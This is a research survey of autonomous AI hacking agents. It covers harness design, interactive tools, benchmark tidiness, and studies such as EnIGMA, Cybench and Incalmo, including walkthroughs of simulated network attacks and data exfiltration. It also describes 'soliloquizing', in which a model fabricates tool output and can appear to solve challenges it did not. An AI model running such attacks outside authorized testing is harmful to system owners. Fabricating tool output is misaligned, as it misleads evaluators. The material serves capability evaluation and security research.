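# Brittleness of AI hacking agents with interactive tools and unfamiliar environments

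## How a hacking agent works a computer, and what can go wrong

An AI hacking agent is a language model that plans an attack on a computer system and runs security tools in a loop to carry it out, with little or no human help. Most published agents do penetration testing, an authorized attack that looks for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. From 2024 onwards, these agents scored higher and higher on security tests but kept failing for mundane reasons. For example, a program stopped to ask a question and got no answer, a scan ran past its time limit, or instructions were written for a different version of a program than the one on the machine. An agent is brittle when small practical obstacles like these make it fail.

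Brittleness matters to anyone who uses a test score to predict what an agent would do on a real network. If agents failed only because they had poor tools, engineers can fix that by supplying better ones. But if they succeeded because the tests were neat, their scores overstate how well they would do on a real network. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the security tasks a leading model can finish with 80% reliability had doubled in length every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length here means the time a human expert needs for the task. At that rate, the models stopped by an obstacle in late 2024 were about five doublings behind those of late 2026.

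### The loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. To act on a computer it needs a harness, also called a scaffold: software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a manual page for programmers who connect the company's Claude models to a computer, sets out the cycle:

1. The harness sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far.
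2. The model replies with a command it wants to run, for instance one that lists the files in a folder.
3. The harness runs the command in a shell, the text interface in which people type commands and read the results, and collects everything the command prints, error messages included.
4. The harness adds that text to the conversation and calls the model again. The model either asks for another command or gives its final answer.

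All the model's information about the computer arrives in step 4. The model receives nothing while a command runs, because Anthropic's tool delivers output only once the harness hands it over. A person who sees "Password:" and a blinking cursor knows what to do next, but the model has no cursor to see, so it relies heavily on how the harness determines that a command has ended. Anthropic's sample code tells the shell to print a unique line as a marker after each command. When that line appears, the output before it is complete.

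### From single commands to a full terminal

Harnesses differ in how much of a shell's functionality they offer. The simplest design opens a new shell for each command and closes it afterwards. The default shell tool in AISI's testing software works this way, according to AISI's *Standard Tools*. Files remain from one command to the next, but if the model moves to another folder, the next command still starts in the original folder.

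A persistent shell stays open for the whole task and keeps the current folder and settings, but it still handles one command at a time, and the harness waits for each to end. Anthropic says its tool's session therefore cannot run commands that wait for typed input, such as the text editor vim or a password prompt.

A full terminal removes that restriction by separating typing from reading. Terminus 2, the reference agent for a benchmark of general command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open (*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, 2026). The agent in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) has one action for sending text and another for capturing the screen, and neither waits for a program to finish. If a program prompts for input, the prompt appears on the screen, and the model can answer it, interrupt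 the program, or open a second shell and work there. But the model now has to decide when to read the screen, which the harness used to handle. If it reads too early, it gets partial output and may mistake it for the full result.

Some tools fall in between. AISI's session tool keeps its state like a persistent shell but also accepts arbitrary text, such as the reply to a password prompt, according to AISI's *inspect ai.tool* reference page.

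### A text editor that never closes

Suppose the task is to change one line in a settings file, and the model issues a command to open the file in vim, as many people would. The harness passes the command to a simple persistent shell, followed by the instruction to print the marker line. Vim opens and waits for keystrokes. The shell cannot print the marker until vim closes, and vim will not close until someone types the command to quit. The model cannot type anything because the harness has not yet returned the output of the last command.

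Without a timeout, a limit on how long a command may run, a command that never finishes would hang the session forever. Anthropic's example sets the limit at 30 seconds. After that, the harness kills the shell and everything the command started, opens a new shell, and reports an error because the command did not finish in time.

That message is accurate but not very helpful, since it would be the same if the computer were slow. A model that assumes slowness will try vim again and lose another 30 seconds, while one that recognizes the cause will change the line with a command that needs no further typing, and finish. The restart also loses the shell's current folder, its settings and any other program that was running in it. For a hacking agent, that may include a remote login that took many steps to obtain.

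### Five kinds of trouble

Vim belongs to the first kind, interactive programs, which keep running and wait for further input. A common example is an installer that shows the prompt "Continue? (y/n)". Security work involves many such programs, including debuggers, remote logins and toolkits that hold open a connection to a machine the agent has already entered. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study built around a working penetration-testing platform, scored ten security tools on how hard they are to integrate and found that those easiest to run by hand are often the hardest to fit into an unattended pipeline.

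The fault was still common in 2026. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source hacking agents and two general coding agents on the same web-security challenges and reviewed more than 1,500 logs by hand. Most of the hacking agents monitored only what a program printed and could not detect that it was waiting for input. One agent, VulnBot, lost up to 120 seconds each time an interactive program blocked it. It averaged 3,425 seconds on the easy challenges it solved, compared with 141 for the fastest agent, although Peng and colleagues attributed part of the delay to VulnBot opening a new remote connection for every execution.

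Copying a large disk takes hours, and a web server runs until someone stops it. A short time limit on commands would stop scans that are still working, but a longer one wastes time when a program has frozen. AISI's software uses a three-minute limit in a sample set-up, and has an option that advises the model to start long jobs in the background and check on them later. AISI notes that the option only adds advice to the tool's description, so it works only if the model follows it. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) relies less on the model. It automatically moves commands to the background if they match one of 16 patterns for servers, and it answers prompts from certain known installers. It stops any other command after 60 seconds without output or 600 seconds in total, so it would also stop a working scan that printed nothing for 61 seconds.

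Unexpected output may be too long, such as a list of a hundred thousand files, or merely unfamiliar, such as an error message in a foreign language. Long output does more harm to a model than to a person because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. In one of Peng and colleagues' runs, the result of a single tool call exceeded the window and crashed the session. Harnesses therefore cut long output. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* keeps the first and last 10,000 characters when the text exceeds its limit, which is sensible but can remove an important line from the middle.

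Many Python scripts written for version 2 fail under version 3. Version mismatches matter more in security, because a weakness present in one release may be gone in the next. Peng and colleagues point out that searching attack notes by similarity of meaning can mislead an agent, because the search treats two version numbers that differ by a digit as almost identical, even though those versions can have entirely different weaknesses.

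In a non-standard configuration, everything works but something is not in its usual place. For example, an administrator might move a log file to another folder, or serve a web page on port 8080 instead of the usual port 80 (a port is a numbered endpoint for network connections). An agent that checks only the usual place finds nothing there, often with no error message, and may wrongly rule out a workable attack route.

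### What test builders tidy away

Peng and colleagues define a benchmark as a controllable, repeatable test environment with a set of measures for scoring what happens in it. The most common kind in this field is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle built to be solvable, which the agent solves by finding a hidden string called the flag. A cyber range is larger. AISI uses the term for controlled, simulated networks that mimic real systems, and the agent has to work through one over many steps. The range that appears most often in research on hacking agents is GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a public practice network of five Windows servers with deliberate weaknesses.

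Test builders keep such environments tidy so that the same run gives the same result months later and a script can do the scoring. The tools work, the solution is known, and there are few distractions and nothing unexpected in the configuration.

An agent's work depends first on which tools are already installed. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each Terminal-Bench task comes with written instructions, a prepared software container, automatic checks and a working reference solution. By contrast, a programming task in *Marathoner* (2026) starts on a bare Linux machine without compilers or package managers, and the agent must install whatever it needs. That run took 11.8 hours and 1,273 tool calls, though most tasks of that size would be long on any machine.

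CTFs also leave out unsolvable targets. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that a CTF normally has one intended path to the flag, whereas a real system may have no exploitable weakness. Being given a CTF is therefore a hint that a solution exists. An agent that has failed ten times on a CTF is right to keep trying, but on a real server the same persistence may waste a week. Many tests give further hints by describing the weakness or starting the agent partway through the attack. In one benchmark in Peng and colleagues' survey, the agent starts with an ordinary user account and is tested only on the step from there to full control.

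The typical capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge also leaves out irrelevant services. It runs a single service in a single container, so whatever the agent finds is probably the thing it should attack. Benchmarks built on CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, can include only the flaws their builders manage to reproduce. Peng and colleagues report that missing dependencies and broken containers keep many out. Software that is hard to set up is therefore less likely to appear in the test.

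Even the large ranges don't fully reproduce a defended network. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI cautioned that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The problem extends beyond security. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in command-line benchmarks often differ from what developers actually do, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine work.

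### Two explanations and three tests

A tooling gap is a failure that disappears when the same model gets a better interface, tool or documentation. A generalization limit is a failure that remains even with good tools, because the model cannot transfer a skill to an unfamiliar situation. The two can look the same from the outside, since in both cases the agent stops without finding the flag, but the results should differ when an experimenter changes only one thing, such as the tools.

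| Change | Prediction for a tooling gap | Prediction for a generalization limit |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the interface, keep the model | The failure goes away | The failure stays |
| Improve the model, keep the interface | The failure stays, unless the new model finds a way round the bad tool | The failure shrinks, if the new model transfers its skills better |
| Change the environment, keep the solution | Success holds as long as the tools still work | Success falls |

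The 2024 experiment EnIGMA, which gave agents a debugger they could operate, is an early instance of the first test. In a more recent one, the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models attack a live company network from a plain command line with no supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points, against 80 for the leader, Claude Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness. The result favours a tooling gap over a generalization limit, with two reservations. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. Also, besides fixing the interface, its harness kept the model on task and helped it recover from errors, which a model with a generalization limit would do badly on its own.

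Results on Terminal-Bench, which covers general command-line tasks and not just hacking, show the effects of changing the harness and changing the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compared public results for 20 models that had each run in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 percentage points. Moving to a newer model could make a larger difference. In Terminus 2, GPT-5 solved 35.2% of tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 54.0% and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 64.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 78.4% in another harness, SageAgent, where 12.1% of its attempts ran out of time, compared with 20.7% in Terminus 2. Terminus 2 already provides a full terminal, so a good harness must contribute more than the ability to type into a waiting program.

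The rise in scores within Terminus 2 is hard to interpret. Newer models may transfer their skills better, or they may simply have learned habits that suit a clumsy interface, such as choosing commands that don't prompt for input. Some harnesses include this habit in their instructions. *Endless Terminals* (2026), for example, tells the model to use non-interactive options. Either change would raise the score, but only better transfer bears on whether there is a limit to generalization.

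For the third test, an experimenter might rename files, move a service to another port or add machines unrelated to the attack, while keeping the route to the flag the same. A lower score then suggests that the agent relied on surface details or had memorized a published solution, but the change may also have broken a tool. For example, a scanner that skips the new port by default won't find the service, however adaptable the model is. The experimenter has to check the logs to tell which of these caused the drop.

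Many failures probably have more than one cause. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work through a command line, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) conclude that model, interface, harness and environment jointly shape behaviour, and that comparing whole systems gives limited grounds for blaming any one part. In Peng and colleagues' experiments with hacking agents, DeepSeek v3.2 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 88 points to 84 in one harness and lost to it by 75 to 94 in another, so which model did better depended on the harness. The first harness limited the number of rounds. On one challenge, Gemini had already found the weakness and where to attack it when the rounds ran out, but the attempt was scored the same as any other failure.

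VulnBot provided the clearest example of an agent error combining with an interface limit. It tried to install a program, the installation failed, and it ran a command that needed the program anyway. The operating system then displayed a prompt offering to install the missing program. The harness could not answer the prompt, so the run froze. This could have been avoided if the interface had let the agent reply, or if the agent had checked that the installation succeeded before running the command.

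## EnIGMA: giving agents a debugger and a live server connection

To see why a program crashes on a particular input, a security researcher runs it in a debugger, which pauses it partway through and shows the contents of its memory. The researcher picks a stopping point, lets the program run that far, checks a few values and picks the next stopping point. Each choice depends on what the previous step showed, so the researcher can't write out the whole session in advance. Many capture-the-flag challenges require the same kind of exchange with a server, which sends a question and then a response that depends on the answer.

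In early 2024, hacking agents could not properly use a debugger or a live server connection. Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *EnIGMA*, described an agent that could, and they presented it as the first to let language models run interactive programs such as debuggers. They released a first version in September 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's models would perform. EnIGMA is still worth studying because the team also measured how the agent performed without the new tools.

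### A second session beside the shell

Earlier agents were designed around a single running shell, according to *Interactive Agent Tools (IATs)*, a documentation page from SWE-agent, the coding-agent project whose design principles EnIGMA follows. These agents could not interact with another program inside that shell or open a separate shell for it. A debugger has its own prompt and commands, so starting one blocked the shell, as vim does.

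EnIGMA gives each interactive program its own session:

1. The agent asks for a debugger. The harness starts it beside the main shell and leaves it running.
2. The agent sends one instruction, such as setting a stopping point. The harness passes it to the debugger and returns the reply.
3. The agent can go back to the main shell to read a file or write a script, while the debugger stays paused where it was.
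4. The agent sends the next instruction or closes the session.

The harness therefore waits only for the debugger's next reply, and no longer for the debugger to finish.

The most common debugger operations (start, stop, advance one step, add a stopping point) have their own commands, which SWE-agent compares to the buttons in a graphical debugger. One general command covers everything else. The second tool connects to a server and sends it data one line at a time, as text or raw bytes. Raw bytes matter because an attack on a compiled program often has to include values that can't be typed on a keyboard.

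These tools support fewer programs than a full terminal, but they are easier for the model to use. A harness built for a debugger can watch for the debugger's prompt and return the output once it is complete, so the model does not have to judge when to read the screen. But each program needs its own tool, and a debugger tool does not help an agent that opens a text editor in the main shell. Incalmo, a later system, replaces the shell entirely with purpose-built commands.

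EnIGMA also includes summarizers for the long output common in security work, especially from decompilers, which turn compiled programs back into approximate source code. One summarizer uses a language model to condense the text, and a simpler one does not. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, chose the simpler one for EnIGMA+, their faster version of the harness, because decompiled programs could exceed some models' context windows. A model has to read the text before summarizing it, so the first summarizer can fail on the longest outputs.

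### How much the tools added

Abramovich and colleagues tested EnIGMA on 390 challenges from four benchmarks and reported the best results to date on three of them: NYU CTF Bench (university level), InterCode-CTF (high-school level), and Cybench (professional level). Zhuo and colleagues report that each challenge had a budget of $3 in model usage and that EnIGMA did well only with leading commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

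*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that EnIGMA solved 13.5% of challenges on NYU CTF Bench, more than three times the previous best. That figure is for the whole system. Researchers measure each part's contribution with an ablation, in which they remove that part and test the system again. The survey puts the gain from the interactive tools at 2.1% and the gain from demonstrations, which are worked examples in the model's instructions, at 6.2%. If these are percentage points across all 390 challenges, the interactive tools account for about eight extra solves and the demonstrations for about 24.

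This is a modest effect for the feature in the paper's title, and rather weak support for He and colleagues' view that interactive tool access is a primary gap between agents and human experts. Demonstrations, which show the model how to approach a challenge without changing the interface, added about three times as much. This suggests that many failures came from not knowing what to do with the tools, and fewer from not having them.

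Zhuo and colleagues kept the harness but changed the model, training Qwen3-32B, whose weights are downloadable, on simulated transcripts. To produce these, they started from published solutions to old challenges and had two language models act them out, one as the player and the other as the computer. In EnIGMA+, the trained model's score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 4.7% to 13.5%, and its average over three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 33.4%. The interface stayed the same, so the tools alone had not been enough for the model before this training. The researchers instructed the simulated player to avoid interactive behaviour that scripted harnesses could not handle, but the transcripts still followed EnIGMA's format, so part of the gain may come from learning this harness rather than learning to hack.

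Some failures came from faults in these benchmarks, not from the tools or the model. Zhuo and colleagues found faults in 6% of the challenges and repaired what they could.

### Fewer frozen runs, but not many more solves

D-CIPHER, EnIGMA's best-known rival, divides the work between three kinds of agent: one writes the initial instructions, one plans, and the others carry out the plan. It does not particularly emphasize interactive programs. On NYU CTF Bench, He and colleagues list D-CIPHER at 19.0% and EnIGMA at 13.5%, and they credit the difference to dividing the work this way.

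That ranking reversed when both agents were tested under equal conditions. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran them on 180 challenges from the same benchmark with three older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each agent had three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. EnIGMA solved more challenges than D-CIPHER with every model, averaging 16.3% to D-CIPHER's 12.6%.

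In the logs, Lee and colleagues labelled an attempt "suspended" when an interactive program or an endless script froze it. Typically, the agent had opened the text editor vi, which never returned control, or run a Python script that never stopped. Suspensions made up 39% of D-CIPHER's failed attempts and 21% of EnIGMA's. EnIGMA's lower share is what one would expect if its tools worked as intended, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

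EnIGMA had far fewer frozen runs than D-CIPHER but not many more solves. It succeeded in 6.2% of attempts, compared with 4.3% for D-CIPHER. Many of its runs instead continued until they reached the spending limit, which accounted for 58% of its failures and 34% of D-CIPHER's.

The remaining freezes came from mistakes in the agent's own code, which a debugger tool cannot fix. In binary exploitation, where the agent has to make a compiled program misbehave, it often wrote a script that waited for a certain output from the program and hung if that output never came. In cryptography challenges, the agent wrote searches with no sensible stopping condition. Better time limits would have contained the damage in both cases.

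EnIGMA's lead over D-CIPHER was partly in the categories where debuggers are most useful, binary exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Averaged over the three models, EnIGMA solved 13% of binary exploitation challenges to D-CIPHER's 9%, and 21% of reverse engineering challenges to D-CIPHER's 16%. The agents tied at 18% on web challenges, where a debugger is less useful. But EnIGMA's largest lead, about seven points, was on miscellaneous puzzles. The number of challenges is also small, so a four-point lead on the 34 binary exploitation challenges amounts to little more than one challenge.

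### Soliloquizing

Abramovich and colleagues also identified a failure they named soliloquizing, in which the model writes the computer's reply itself instead of waiting for it. A language model works by continuing text, and the record of a hacking session alternates between commands and replies. After writing a command, the model may therefore continue with a plausible reply, then another command and another reply. It can produce a whole debugging session without the harness running any of the commands.

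Invented tool output is so harmful in debugging because the useful part of a debugger's output is what nobody can guess, such as where in memory the program has put a variable on this particular run. An invented address looks as credible in the conversation as a real one, and every later step relies on it. If the agent then fails, someone skimming the log may conclude that the model misread the debugger's output, when there was no output to read. To tell the difference, the reader has to compare the conversation with the harness's record of what it ran.

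Soliloquizing can also make an agent look better than it is. Abramovich and colleagues reported it in their analysis of data leakage, the presence of test solutions in a model's training data. A model that remembers a published solution could invent a session that ends in the correct flag, and a pass-or-fail test would count the challenge as solved. According to He and colleagues, solve rates cannot reveal soliloquizing.

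A harness can block the simplest form by cutting off the model's output after the first command. Adding more interactive tools would not help, because the model has to wait for a tool's real response to benefit from it.

It is uncertain by how much leakage raised EnIGMA's scores. Lee and colleagues also entered both agents in five live competitions in 2025, whose challenges were new and had no published solutions. EnIGMA solved 7.2% of these challenges, less than half its rate on NYU CTF Bench. Ratings from a site that tracks such competitions suggest that the two sets were broadly similar in difficulty, though the live challenges were somewhat harder on average. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of leakage. Evolve-CTF and NetSecGame are closer to a controlled test because they keep the task the same and change its surface details.

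### A full terminal in Cybench

While the EnIGMA team built a tool for each program, a group at Stanford tried giving models a general terminal. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, assembled 40 professional-level challenges and compared four agent designs with the two best models of the day:

- Structured bash: the model runs ordinary shell commands, and before each one it writes a reflection on the last result, a plan, its current thinking and a log of past commands.
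- Action-only: the model gives only the command.
- Pseudoterminal: the model types into a full terminal.
- Web search: the structured design with a search tool added.

Each agent had three attempts at a challenge, with up to 15 rounds per attempt. In a second, guided test, the agents first worked through a series of smaller questions that led towards the flag.

| Design | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unguided | GPT-4o, unguided | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o, guided |
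|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Action-only | 15.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Pseudoterminal | 20.0% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Each challenge is worth 2.5 points, so in the unguided test Claude solved one more challenge with the pseudoterminal and GPT-4o solved three fewer. Differences this small could easily be luck, but the logs provide evidence that they are real.

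In the pseudoterminal, GPT-4o had to end each command with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter. It sometimes left the newline out, so the command didn't run and the harness reported that it had received no output for 30 seconds. In one run, GPT-4o attributed the problem to a probable fault in the terminal. It took eight more rounds to add the newline, then left it out again. In an earlier attempt at the same challenge, it had included the newline every time.

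Neither explanation of brittleness fully accounts for this. Claude handled the same interface without trouble, so the model was clearly part of the problem. But the newline rule was also awkwardly designed, and a harness could have added the character automatically.

Claude made its best use of the pseudoterminal on Robust CBC, a cryptography challenge that took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. With ordinary shell commands, Claude never managed to connect to the challenge's server, and two of its attempts hit a 120-second limit. With the pseudoterminal, it started scanning a very large address range, then interrupted the scan after two rounds because it was making no progress. It then scanned ten addresses, found the server and connected to it.

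The agent still did not solve the challenge. The attack required several insights into cryptography, and no model managed it, even with guidance. The interface had been a bottleneck here, and once that was fixed, the agent ran into a harder one. A gain from better tools shows that the old tools were holding the agent back somewhere, but the remaining failures may have a different cause.

Web search unexpectedly helped Claude with a challenge that required exchanging several messages with a server. Claude's usual connection tool was poorly suited to this, but after a search, Claude wrote a Python program to handle the exchange. The harness can run such a program as an ordinary command that finishes, so an agent doesn't need an interactive tool if it can plan its side of the exchange in advance.

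### Palisade's agents without interactive tools

Three months after the first version of EnIGMA, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2024) tested an agent that couldn't use text editors or any other interactive programs. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, they explain that they banned these programs partly to make the agent more reliable. The agent used o1-preview to plan and GPT-4o to think and act, with up to 30 rounds per attempt. It solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF challenges (95%), whereas EnIGMA had solved 72 of 100.

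The comparison was not quite fair because Palisade allowed five attempts at each challenge and excluded 15 challenges, most of which depended on internet resources that were no longer available. But even if all 72 challenges EnIGMA solved were among the remaining 85, its score would be 85%.

Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of their agent at a time:

| Change | Challenges solved, out of 85 |
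|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 rounds instead of 30 | 77 |
| Benchmark's original way of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o for thinking and acting | 71 |

The two largest losses came from using a weaker model and from reverting to a less reliable way of reading the model's commands. The second is a tooling problem, but a much more basic one than the lack of a debugger. The extra software included programs that the model had tried to run but that weren't installed.

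Palisade's result shows that interactive tools were unnecessary for easy challenges, but it is much weaker evidence about hard ones. Only one of the 85 challenges was in binary exploitation, where a debugger matters most, and Zhang and colleagues report that the creators of InterCode-CTF took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each challenge. An agent seldom needs to interact at length with a running program on tasks that short.

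Leakage is a concern here too. On one challenge, Palisade's agent used a web address that belonged to a different challenge in the benchmark. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the models had probably seen part of the benchmark in training, though they believed the improvements from better agent design were genuine.

### Interactive terminals in 2026

By late 2026, leading models could complete most tasks in one benchmark with a plain terminal. On 1 October, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra second at 87.3%. Both used the Terminus 2 harness, which provides a full terminal but no special debugger or server tool. GPT-4o had struggled with a similar terminal two years earlier. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* reports that version 2.0 of the benchmark had 89 tasks, including some in security and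 debugging.

More elaborate harnesses still gave somewhat better results. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard in mid-2026, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2. Claude 5 Fable scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a gap within the margins of error. Both companies' harnesses differ from Terminus 2 in many ways, so these gaps cannot be attributed to the handling of interactive programs.

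Smaller models still get stuck. *Terminal-World* (2026) reviews failed runs by a 32-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In some of them, the terminal was waiting for input, such as at an interactive prompt. The model recognized that it was stuck, but did not look for another way out when its first attempt failed. Bin and colleagues treat interpreting output and recovering from failure as separate skills, and this model could interpret the output but did not recover. It could already type anything into the terminal, so its failure looks more like a limit of the model than a gap in its tools.

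Individual errors mattered less with a stronger model. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) analysed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, a system for managing business processes. Shell errors and failed requests were about as common in successful tasks as in failed ones, so the paper attributes the failures to a lack of progress on the task rather than to unreliable tools. However, the tasks were office work, where the agent has little need for debuggers.

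*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026), the most extensive recent comparison, ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday work tasks with messy files and conflicting data. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, with average scores ranging only from 42.9% to 45.2% between harnesses. But an average over many models can hide large effects on individual models that cancel out. In Cybench, the pseudoterminal helped one model and hurt the other, and an average of the two would have shown only a small loss.

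Even the best hacking agents still need a harness that lets them send input to a running program and read its output. For the strongest models, a general terminal now seems to meet most of that need. Purpose-built debugger commands probably help weaker models more, because they leave fewer chances to forget a newline or read the screen too early. Strong models may also need fewer rounds in a long debugging session with these commands, but Terminal-Bench scores do not show whether this is true, because they do not separate tasks that need a debugger from the rest.

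Models that score high on Terminal-Bench 2.1 can still struggle with harder terminal tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.8% on version 2.1 with only Terminus 2, but on the 74 harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0 it scored 34.4% in Codex, which was the best result.

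## Incalmo: replacing shell commands with high-level actions

EnIGMA gave models better access to security tools, but the model still had to write every instruction. With Incalmo, the model names a task, such as scanning a network, and ordinary software works out the commands, runs them and returns a short result. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested Incalmo on simulated company networks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of 40 networks with a plain shell and on 37 with Incalmo.

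Few experiments show such a large apparent tooling gap. But Incalmo may be more than an interface, since it also contains much of the know-how the models seemed to lack.

### Five actions in place of a shell

Programmers call software like Incalmo an abstraction layer because it hides details from whoever uses it. The model can request five actions:

| Action | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Runs two standard scanners to find machines and vulnerable services |
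| Move to another machine | Finds a matching exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in a library and runs it |
| Gain more control of a machine | Does the same for flaws that give an ordinary user full control |
| Find information | Searches common folders for data and login details |
| Copy data out | Finds the shortest route back to the attacker's machine and sends the data along it |

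A run proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives a goal, a range of network addresses and a 147-line description of what it can request.
2. It writes a short Python function that requests an action, for instance a scan of one network from one machine.
3. A program written for that action converts the request into low-level commands and runs them.
4. Another program reads the output and records any new machines, services and logins in a database.
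5. The model gets back a brief result, such as two addresses, and writes its next request.

The model can also query the database, or use a route finder to see which attacks look possible given what it has found so far. It never has to read a scanner's raw output or respond to a tool's interactive prompt.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.5 attacked a replica of the network of Equifax, the American credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. A scan found two web servers. The model moved onto one of them, searched it and found logins for 48 databases, then copied the data from each. The attack took 54 minutes and included some wasted steps, such as starting with an attempt to gain full control of its own machine when it already had full control.

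### Results on 40 networks

Singer and colleagues built ten of the networks by hand, basing some on real attacks, and generated the other 30 with a program. The hand-built networks have 25 to 50 machines each. The attacker's targets, called critical assets, are data files to steal or important machines to control. All the flaws were already publicly known, and nobody defended the networks.

Sonnet 4 had five 75-minute attempts at each network. The shell version used an expert-written prompt and was the best of the earlier systems the team had tried.

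| Result, out of 40 networks | Plain shell | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one attempt | 3 | 37 |
| At least one asset in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| At least half the assets, all attempts combined | 0 | 21 |
| Every asset, all attempts combined | 0 | 9 |

The headline figure of 37 uses the loosest of these standards, which counts one stolen file in five attempts as success, but the gap is large on every measure.

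The team also ran ten models with Incalmo on the hand-built networks, and each succeeded on six to nine networks. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine, while larger models with a plain shell succeeded on two. On the Equifax network, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 stole the data from every database using Incalmo, while Sonnet 4 with a shell stole only one file. Singer and colleagues conclude that the abstraction layer matters more than model size.

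### What went wrong in the shell

To find out why the shell attacks failed, the team wrote a reference solution for each hand-built network as an attack graph. Each point is a state the attacker can reach, such as control of a web server, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. The Equifax graph has 246 states. In an earlier version of the study, which covered only the hand-built networks, models with a shell reached between 1% and 30% of the states.

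Singer and colleagues then sorted the models' commands on two networks, the Equifax replica and a chain of machines that each held the login for another. They called a command irrelevant if its program and the machine it ran on did not appear in the reference solution. They counted a relevant command as wrongly carried out if it had a syntax error or the wrong settings.

The models had more trouble choosing what to do than writing the commands correctly. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of commands were irrelevant. Models tried to guess passwords, looked for badly configured files and attacked services that had no exploitable flaw. Of the relevant commands, 6% to 41% were wrong, so at most about 22% of all commands (41% of the remaining 53%) were relevant but wrong.

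Wrong commands could still have disproportionate effects. In some runs, a model scanned a machine with the wrong settings and missed its vulnerabilities. It then gave up on the machine instead of correcting the scan, and so lost a workable attack route.

The share of irrelevant commands probably overstates how aimless the models were, because the reference solution came from people who already knew the network. Any real attacker has to try some things that turn out not to help. The categories also don't account for whether a command finished, so a correctly written scan that hit a time limit would count as correct. The figures therefore don't measure how often frozen programs or short timeouts caused failures.

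### Removing parts of Incalmo

The team tested which parts of Incalmo caused the improvement. First, they replaced the five actions with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. These mirror the building blocks of Incalmo's larger actions. They were ready-made, so the model no longer had to get the syntax right.

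None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks, which shows that error-free commands were not enough. The models also needed the software to combine small steps into larger ones. But this variant did not let them type their own commands, so they lost the shell's flexibility. That may be why they did slightly worse than the large models with a plain shell.

In a second variant, the models kept the five actions but could not consult the database or the route finder. They still succeeded on some networks, but on one to five fewer, depending on the model.

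For the third variant, Singer and colleagues replaced the ordinary software behind the actions with Sonnet 3.5, which had at most ten exchanges to carry out each task by writing low-level commands. Sonnet failed on all three test networks when it handled all five kinds of task, but succeeded on all three when it handled only movement between machines and the software did the rest. The team saw promise in Sonnet's handling of every task except searching a machine for information.

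A model can therefore manage most of these tasks separately and still fail when it has to do them all. Modest error rates are enough to cause this, since an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time. The cap of ten exchanges per task may also have hurt performance.

### A tool, or a substitute for the skill?

Most of the failures went away when the interface changed and the model, networks and time limit stayed the same, which points to a tooling gap. Smaller, weaker models also planned attacks successfully once they had the new interface, which would be odd if the large models had failed because they could not plan an attack.

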